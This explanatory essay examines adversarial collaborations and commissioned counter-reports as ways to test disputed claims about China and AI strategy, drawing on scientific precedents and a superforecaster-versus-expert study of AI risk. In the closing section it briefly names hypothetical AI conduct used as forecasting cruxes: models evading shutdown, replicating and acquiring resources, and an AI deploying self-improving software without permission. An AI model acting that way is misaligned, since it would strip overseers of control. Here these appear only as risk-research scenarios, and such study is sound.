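# Adversarial collaborations and commissioned counter-reports on disputed AI strategy claims

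## What are adversarial collaborations and counter-reports, and which AI claims are they meant to test?

An adversarial collaboration is a research project designed and carried out jointly by people on opposite sides of a dispute. A counter-report is an assessment commissioned from a second team to challenge or check an existing one. Researchers in psychology and economics have run adversarial collaborations for decades. Governments have ordered counter-reports on military threats, most famously in 1976, when an outside group called Team B re-examined the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. Both formats could in principle be applied to a newer dispute over what China wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and what the United States should do about it.

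That quarrel flared up in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Beijing objected too, because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips away from China. Stan (2026) reported its hostile response in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Within the week Leavy (2026) had published *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI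 and Google DeepMind were still pleading for strict limits, all on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

None of these people had to answer the others' best arguments. Amodei wrote for his own website, Leavy wrote for the opinion site UnHerd, and Trump was talking to reporters at a golf tournament. Many people who invoke China also admit they know little about it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls very intelligent people around the industry who told him they were not China experts and then cited China to defend America's AI strategy.

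People also use the race with China to argue for opposing policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* describes a Washington summit where nearly everyone wanted America to win, but few agreed on what that implied. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, proposed measuring victory by market share, which favours selling American chips abroad, including to China. Amodei called selling them to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios's reporters concluded that the race had become an "all-purpose card" that could be used to support almost any position.

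### How the two formats work

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes adversarial collaboration as a technique for resolving scientific conflicts by having investigators with clashing models design studies together to test their competing predictions. Normally each camp runs its own studies. In one example from the paper, a group of researchers found that "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, have a small to medium effect on behaviour. Another group made different assumptions about the same data and found no effect. Both results were defensible, and a reader had no good way to reconcile them.

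In an adversarial collaboration, the two groups would have had that argument before looking at the results. They begin by working out what they disagree about, which isn't always obvious, because opponents sometimes use the same word for different things. Then they agree on how to measure what is in dispute and how to analyse the data, and each side writes down its predictions. They also promise to publish the results whichever side they favour. Participants told Isch and colleagues that a written agreement of this kind works "almost as a contract". At the end the two sides write a joint report, which can list any remaining disagreements.

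Many projects add an arbiter, a neutral person who runs the process and rules on disputes between the sides. Arbiters whom Isch and colleagues questioned had paused heated meetings and moved the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate with each separately. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that her own views could not influence her.

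Unlike an adversarial collaboration, a counter-report doesn't require the two sides to cooperate. Someone who doubts an assessment, or has to rely on it, hires a second team to examine the same question. The commissioner may give that team the same evidence and ask for its own conclusion, which intelligence agencies call competitive analysis, or may ask it only to find flaws in the first assessment. Either way, the two teams need not agree on a test, and someone else has to judge the two resulting documents.

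A counter-report is easier to start than an adversarial collaboration. An adversarial collaboration on Chinese AI policy would need a prominent person who believes there is an AI race and another who doubts it, both willing to say in advance what evidence would count against their view. A congressional committee that wanted a counter-report could pay for one. But the committee might be no better able to tell which report is right, and it would have chosen the second team itself, perhaps knowing what that team would find.

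Several more familiar practices resemble these formats but don't serve the same purpose. In a public debate, such as the exchanges at the Axios summit, speakers address an audience, and no one has to say what evidence would make them concede. A devil's advocate is assigned to object and may not believe the objections, so colleagues who know this can discount them, whereas a counter-report team investigates and puts its own name to a conclusion. Peer reviewers check other people's work, but usually only after the authors have chosen the methods and collected the data, and they recommend changes or rejection rather than producing a rival study. Journals also print critical comments followed by the authors' reply. A scholar who had been through both told Isch and colleagues that comment and reply was "much more confrontational, much less constructive" than adversarial collaboration.

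### Three claims about China

Officials often take it for granted that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, has said that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The claim has fewer defenders among specialists. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics comes close to defending it, but calls himself an outlier. He says Chinese firms care more about AGI than most people believe, and points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. In the Brookings Institution's podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), which also plays the Burgum clip, Kyle Chan of Brookings describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but mainly wants to spread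 it through factories, hospitals and government offices. An article in The Wire China goes further and describes the AGI race as one between American companies, with Chinese AGI as the justification.

Trump's answer in Ireland implies that an American slowdown would hand China the lead. Thompson says the argument he hears most often is that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but cannot unless China does, and China will not. Before the 2026 dispute, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had urged the United States to beat China in his essay *Situational Awareness*, warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first"; Mark Brakel replied that cooperation with China would serve the American interest better. Amodei, now the most prominent opponent of the claim, holds that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for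 safety work while the United States kept its lead. Scott Alexander defends a more modest position in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that America has about ten times China's compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models) and that the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could then train one about 9.8 times the size. His calculation covers rules on testing and disclosure; a year's pause would need a different one.

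The remaining claim is that US export controls hold China back. These rules limit the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese firms, whether in China or abroad, and China's access to the machines that make such chips. For instance, an American supplier needs a licence to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, defended the controls before a Senate committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) calls compute China's main chokepoint and reads Chinese complaints about chip shortages as signs of "a policy that is biting". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Critics mostly dispute the controls' long-term effect. Chan grants in the Brookings podcast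 that the controls are slowing Chinese labs now, but argues that they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which could leave it with an unlimited supply. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is harsher, describing the controls, which the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, as sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial.

People do not split into the same two camps on all three claims. Amodei rejects the argument that slowing down would forfeit the lead, but he wants tighter chip controls, and his company, Anthropic, argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must stay ahead. Chan doubts the AGI race and partly accepts the case for controls. Anyone setting up a test would therefore have to recruit a separate pair of opponents for each claim and watch for people with a stake in the answer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an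 AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, lists Tarun Chhabra among those behind the original controls. He now defends them on behalf of a company whose Chinese rivals they restrain.

### What opponents would have to agree on

In an adversarial collaboration, Chan and Chorzempa would first look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what at least one of them believes about the main dispute. One candidate is whether Beijing starts steering scarce chips towards the labs that train the largest models and away from everyone else. If it did, Chan might have to concede that the government was racing after all. They might also find that they disagree less than they seem to, because Chorzempa was talking about firms, while Chan was talking about the country as a whole and allows that some Chinese founders speak of AGI.

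The two sides would need time to agree on what AGI means. R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the Brookings podcast, remarks that no memo will arrive on the day someone reaches AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. In November 2026, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, used Chan's phrasing to express a different view: Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Chan and jacquesthibs may well be describing the same companies but defining AGI differently.

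Once the terms are clear, the parties can turn a crux into a forecasting question. Such a question needs a resolution, an observable event that settles it under rules the parties fixed in advance. For example, they could replace "Is China winning?", which has no resolution, with "Will a Chinese company's model stand first in this named ranking on 31 December 2027?", which anyone can check on that day. The organisers may then invite superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. A typical recruit would be an accountant with no background in AI who had repeatedly outperformed other forecasters on questions about elections and wars, and who had no career-long commitment to either side.

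The slowdown claim calls for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or does not happen. A forecaster might put the chance that a Chinese lab leads at the end of 2028 at 30% if American labs slow down for a year, and at 20% if they do not. The difference of ten percentage points is the forecaster's estimate of how much the slowdown would raise that chance. Trump's remark implies a large difference, while Amodei's essay implies a difference close to zero so long as the slowdown is coordinated. Because American labs will either slow down or not, only one forecast in each pair can be checked against what happens.

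Chip controls raise the same difficulty about the past. Edelman asks whether China would have made such an expensive push for its own chips if Washington had never restricted sales, and adds that "we may never know". Feith is sure it would have, because Beijing's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. No future event will directly settle this crux of their disagreement, so an adversarial collaboration would have to find something observable that both accept as a proxy.

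Searches up to December 2026 found no completed adversarial collaboration on any of the three claims. The closest precedent in method is a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought superforecasters and AI experts together on a different question, the risk that AI poses to humanity. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is the closest in subject. Perry World House and RAND commissioned its papers from experts in AI, international relations and national security. Commissioning papers collects different views in one volume, but it does not require contributors to say beforehand what would change their minds.

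## How well have adversarial collaborations worked in science?

Adversarial collaborations in science have usually produced good experiments and narrowed disagreements, but the losing side has hardly ever admitted that it lost. The record is short, as Isch and colleagues found only 18 projects when they searched in 2022, mostly in psychology and economics.

### The first attempts

The earliest published adversarial collaboration in psychology seems to be a 1988 paper by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, which Christopher Castille describes in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham and Erez, with Locke as mediator, disagreed about whether people commit more to a goal, and perform better, when they help set it. Erez's experiments indicated that they do, while Latham's indicated that helping makes no substantial difference.

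Latham and Erez began by comparing their studies for differences in procedure that could explain their conflicting results. They found many, including some that the published papers had left out. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part and told them the goal was "difficult but attainable", while Erez's only told them what score to reach. Erez had groups of five or six discuss their goals, whereas Latham paired one supervisor with one participant. Half of Erez's participants had already chosen their own goals before the experimenter assigned new ones, which may have annoyed them. Erez also worked in Israel, and Latham in the United States and Canada.

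Latham and Erez each designed two experiments, and research assistants ran all four. The two agreed afterward that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one, provided that the person assigning it also makes the case for it ("tell and sell"). Most of the other differences mattered little, or affected how committed people felt without changing how they performed. Erez's curt instructions were therefore probably a large part of why the two lines of research had conflicted. Some disagreement remained, and all three scholars wrote separate commentaries at the end of the paper.

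Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Locke told them the method was good but not new, and they apologised to their predecessors in an *Erratum* in November 2001.

Their own dispute concerned a puzzle in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda. She was 31, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

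Ralph Hertwig suspected that people were misreading the word "and". A reader might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean both groups added together, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone who is either. In Munich he had asked students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions, using a separate group of 30 students for each key wording. Their average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When he instead wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average fell to 125 and the error disappeared.

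Kahneman granted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that the ambiguity explained his results. The two men settled on a phrase about which they made opposite predictions: "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected the extra verb to remove the ambiguity, and the error with it. Kahneman expected the error to persist. They designed three experiments together with Barbara Mellers, who served as arbiter and collected the data. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. In two of the experiments the form also listed unrelated filler categories, such as high school teachers. These were the average answers:

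| Experiment | Filler categories | Bank tellers | Combined, with "and" | Combined, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, the new wording made no difference, as Kahneman had predicted. Both men had also expected "who are" to get rid of the error, and both were wrong. Hertwig then asked for a version without fillers, and this time his prediction came true. Kahneman responded with a version that had five fillers and an instruction to rank the categories first, and the error came back. None of the three had anticipated that the fillers would matter so much.

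Afterwards they agreed that fillers prompt people to compare categories, which makes the error more likely. They still disagreed about whether ambiguity explained the results. Kahneman considered that explanation "conclusively rejected" by the two experiments with fillers, though he called the result without them "a complete surprise" and guessed that people who see only one item read it more carefully. Hertwig thought ambiguity explained the no-filler result well. He also argued that a researcher could make the error appear by choosing the right fillers: between the second and third experiments, the estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for the "and are" combination hardly changed.

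*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated and extended the work with a new sample. It found the error again with the Linda story and no support for the ambiguity explanation. A companion story about a man called James, which the original team had also used, produced no error. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed. On the point that had divided the two men, though, this independent study supported Kahneman more clearly than the joint project had.

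### Kahneman's protocol

The 2001 paper also contains a procedure for future adversaries. Kahneman had drafted it, and the three revised it in the light of their own mishaps. It has eight steps:

1. A scholar who feels the urge to write a critique, or to run an experiment refuting someone else's, considers proposing joint research instead. If the theories or the laboratories' routines differ a lot, the two sides ask a colleague they trust to be the arbiter, who also collects the data.
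2. The two sides agree on the details of a first study. Each tries to identify results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and states beforehand how it would interpret results that went against its theory. The arbiter records all this so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, they include in the first study a replication that both accept.
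4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one additional experiment.
5. They commit to a single article with all of them as authors. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the sides still differ, each writes its own discussion, within a length limit that the arbiter enforces.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. The article then has to explain what happened.
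7. Everyone works quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay tends to breed discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and the participants warn editors that demands for major revisions could create impossible problems.

The second step is the hardest to take honestly. Researchers can nearly always find something wrong with an experiment whose result they dislike, but doing so is much harder once they have written down in advance that such a result would count. The fourth step makes some allowance for second thoughts, because Mellers and her co-authors expected disliked results to prompt a "fount of hindsight wisdom" and gave each side one chance to act on it. The sixth gives the arbiter some leverage, since a side that hates the results can leave the collaboration but cannot suppress them.

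Mellers and colleagues proposed to judge an adversarial collaboration by whether it yields surprising results, good discussion and new hypotheses to test. They did not require agreement, and reported that they themselves "did not agree when they began the collaboration, nor do they agree now". Their Linda project easily meets these criteria, but it might have been less useful to a minister who needed to know within days whether Hertwig was right.

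### What the participants say

Isch and colleagues asked 87 participants in adversarial collaborations whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, replied. About 34% of those who replied reported that the collaboration had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, and 24% reported no shift. The other 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

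Even the 34% is less impressive than it looks. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved by similar amounts or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results fitted the other side's view better than their own.

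Most of the 29 still liked the method. They usually found it harder than their other projects, with long arguments about how to measure things, but serious personal conflict was rare. Most rated the resulting work above their other research, and none rated it below. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances.

However, everyone who replied to the survey had finished a project or nearly finished one. The researchers knew of one team that had given up on a joint paper and published separately, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered their messages. The survey therefore cannot show how often collaborations fail, or whether people in the failed ones came away angrier and more certain than before. Its figures on conflict and on willingness to try again probably make the method look better than it is, and its figures on belief change may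 do so too. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, two of the survey's three authors, have also promoted adversarial collaboration and took part in one of the projects on their list.

An arbiter of several projects offered the kinder explanation that so few people change their minds because the results so far had not required them to. Those results tended to show that "both sides were perhaps exaggerating beforehand".

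*Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent adversarial collaboration on racial bias. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair Black or White faces with good or bad words. Psychologists have argued for years about whether indirect tests like this predict behaviour. Jordan Axt of McGill University brought together believers, sceptics and some neutral observers to design a study that would be informative whatever the result. They had 2,114 White American adults divide money with Black and White partners, accept or reject other people's offers, rate résumés and choose between job applicants. A few days later, the same people took four indirect tests and answered five direct questionnaires about their racial attitudes.

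The questionnaires predicted behaviour much better than the indirect tests, which explained about 2.5% of the variation in behaviour beyond what the questionnaires already captured. On average, the participants also showed a pro-White bias on the tests but a slight pro-Black bias in their behaviour. Both believers and sceptics can find support in these results, because the effect exists but is tiny. David March, a psychologist outside the project, called it "modest" but apparently real. People now have an agreed number, but they still disagree about whether 2.5% matters across a whole society, which this kind of experiment cannot settle.

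Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is much more critical. It complains that such projects are rare, that they do not overcome human bias, and that the adversaries often agree only that "more research is needed". It favors using AI to help declare a winner. The survey does show that adversaries seldom concede. But the Linda and racial-bias projects both produced evidence that neither side would have produced alone, and outsiders can use that evidence even if the adversaries never change their minds.

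### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent collaboration tested two competing theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory, championed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory, proposed by Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

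Proponents of both theories worked with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the main paper. The team had preregistered the design, the predictions and their interpretation, putting them on record in advance. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported results from 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature. Participants looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. The researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, with sensors for the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes inside the skull.

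Each theory failed an important test. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity, or "ignition", both when an image appeared and when it vanished, because the person's conscious experience changes each time. The researchers found no burst when the image vanished. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of the field, insensitive equipment cannot explain this, since other parts of the brain responded clearly to the disappearance and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this.

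The consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a failed prediction counts against a research programme but does not by itself refute it. Tononi's side accepted that the synchronisation prediction had failed but stressed that its other two had held up, since the back of the cortex carried the most information about what people were seeing and stayed active while they saw it. Workspace theorists published their own interpretation of the same data.

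The two sides could still disagree because they had agreed beforehand on what would count as a failed prediction, but not on how badly a failure would damage the theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. An experiment can compare theories only if each of them predicts something about it, and theories of consciousness often set out to explain different things. The adversaries may therefore compromise on an experiment that tests only a peripheral part of a theory. If the prediction fails, the theory's proponents can say, perhaps fairly, that it was never central.

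Robinson's team belongs to another consortium, INTREPID, which is testing three theories and has tried to address this problem. For every experiment, each theory's leader records a prediction and their confidence in it, so that a failed prediction counts more against the theory if it was made confidently. In one experiment, a target fades from a person's awareness while remaining on the screen. One theory confidently predicts that the target will reappear sooner if the person moves their eyes towards it than if the screen reproduces the same movement for them. The other two make only weak predictions. Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena are each collecting data and will analyse it separately, and the team asks readers to withhold judgment until all the experiments are finished.

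The Cogitate results did not reduce tension in the wider field. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that in 2023, after the initial results came out, many researchers signed an open letter dismissing integrated information theory as unscientific. The same article mentions a review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, so a clear win for either side would have left at least 20 others unaddressed. The one clear concession came from the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would by then have found consciousness in the brain. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* presents the Cogitate results as support for Koch's concession, but he could concede the bet without giving up the theory he favours. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories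 of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories again, in monkeys and mice.

### Language models as assistants

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda dispute, has since tried using AI for some of the preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a dispute about why people overestimate the size of minorities. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) summarises the experiments behind it. When 45% of the faces in a display were Black, American participants put the figure above half. People also overestimated White faces when they made up 25% of a display, but by less than they overestimated Black faces at the same share. Other researchers disputed the interpretation, and the two camps disagreed about whether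 people exaggerate a group's numbers more when it is also a minority where they live.

Large language models extracted and organised each camp's claims from the published exchange, which helped the team find the central disagreements. The models also drafted some experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' own communities. Participants exaggerated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

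This project ended better than most of the earlier ones, but it is hard to know why. Mellers and colleagues did not run the same dispute without the language models, and they do not claim to have shown that the models helped. The camps might have agreed anyway because the data were clear, and the team also included Tetlock and Clark, who have plenty of practice at adversarial collaboration. The models may mainly have saved labour in working out what the dispute was about, which participants in earlier projects found the most tiring stage. The agreement was also limited to the people who took part. In February 2026 Kardosh and Sklar were still arguing with a different group, which attributes much of the overestimation to the way people answer survey questions when they are unsure.

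### What a dispute about Beijing would lack

The adversaries in all these projects could run another experiment if they disliked the result of the first. Hertwig, for example, asked for a version without fillers and got one. Twenty years later, a team that had never met the adversaries could try again with new participants. Researchers can't run such experiments on how China would respond to an American slowdown, because there is only one Chinese government and they have no comparison group.

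The scientists also had data that both sides accepted. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about what an average of 21.8 meant, but both accepted the figure. The evidence on what Chinese leaders intend consists of speeches, budgets, procurement notices and secret intelligence, and one specialist may see a plan where another sees a slogan meant to please superiors. Unlike the students who read about Linda, who had no reason to mislead anyone, a government has reasons to hide a crash programme or exaggerate one, and it may change its behaviour once it learns what foreigners are watching for. Kahneman's protocol also requires an arbiter to take control of the data, which would be impossible if some of it were classified.

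Timing is also a problem, because the protocol is meant to be quick but a government's plans may take years to become visible. By then, the people who made the predictions may have changed jobs, and the policy they were arguing about may already be in force.

Much of the protocol would still work for two China specialists, but they would need a substitute for the experiment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute used forecasts for this purpose in the dispute over AI's risk to humanity.

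## What happened when superforecasters and AI experts tried to resolve their dispute about AI risk?

The two groups did not resolve their dispute. After eight weeks of paid argument in the spring of 2023, the typical sceptic still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, and the typical worried expert still put it at one in five. But the project weakened some popular explanations for the disagreement and produced a list of events that each side said would change its mind.

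### The tournament that exposed the gap

The dispute became apparent in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in various fields, answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The tournament had four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, which gave them a reason to share good arguments.

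The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more pessimistic about the other threats, but the gap was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

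Readers of the results soon offered explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, thought engagement had fallen over the months. If they were right, better-informed people with more time for the subject should have moved closer to agreement.

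### Eight weeks of argument

To test this, the institute ran a much smaller project between 1 April and 31 May 2023, with 22 people and AI as the only topic. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and had seemed easy to work with. For the other side, the organisers wanted 11 people who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first names. The organisers then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these recruits also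 had good public forecasting records.

Participants could work three to ten hours a week, and the institute paid them by the hour up to that limit. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics worked more partly because the institute asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

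The two sides argued mainly on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened in a few exchanges that turned combative. Their role was much like that of the arbiter in Kahneman's protocol, except that the participants worked with forecasts instead of experimental data.

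Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, almost all of which would resolve by 2030, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. They asked 33 questions in total and chose four for participants to work on more closely, for about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened.

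The institute defined an existential catastrophe very strictly. Either humanity had to go extinct, or civilisation had to collapse so badly that for at least a million years the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. These were the forecasts of such a catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
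|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but little of that came from persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had increased after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One of these three had cut their forecast from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which may have come up in the debate. The fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average forecast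 fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose slightly.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which readers of the tournament's results had favoured, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments or had not understood them.

To check this, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the ones its opponents gave for that view. The lists matched well. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list for the sceptics' side. Both groups' arguments for concern included the speed of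 recent progress, the commercial incentives to be careless, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and instrumental convergence (the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off).

Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied, compared with one sceptic. Some people on both sides still thought their opponents had missed the point or had their facts wrong.

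Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the misunderstanding theory in the body of their report and "strong" evidence in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a student can list the three best arguments for a position without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and the researchers allow that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. But Alexander's suspicion that the superforecasters had simply not met the arguments seems unlikely, since these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on them.

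### The search for cruxes

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. The institute scored each event on two measures. Value of information is how far a person expects their own forecast to move once they learn whether the event happens, and value of discrimination is how far that knowledge should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Both measures account for probability, so an event that would greatly raise someone's estimate of the risk counts for little if that person thinks it almost impossible.

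The table gives each group's median answers to a selection of the questions. The median sceptic started from a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the median concerned participant from 25%, so an answer close to a group's starting figure means that the event would hardly change that group's forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
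|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that some technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
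| Two major powers spend at least a year in a declared war | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Governments enforce an international pause in AI development for six months | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The best crux for bringing people together was the one about dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could do three things "in the wild": devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The institute looked at all 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In 49 of them, this question would be expected to narrow the gap more than any other that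 resolves by 2030. The runner-up was best for only seven pairs. (It asked whether an AI would, without permission, write and deploy software that was better at writing AI software.)

Even so, answering the winning question would be expected to narrow the typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that would come from a negative answer. If evaluators have found nothing of the kind by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to about 22.8%. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but only to 1%, and this sceptic thought a positive answer had only a 1% chance of happening.

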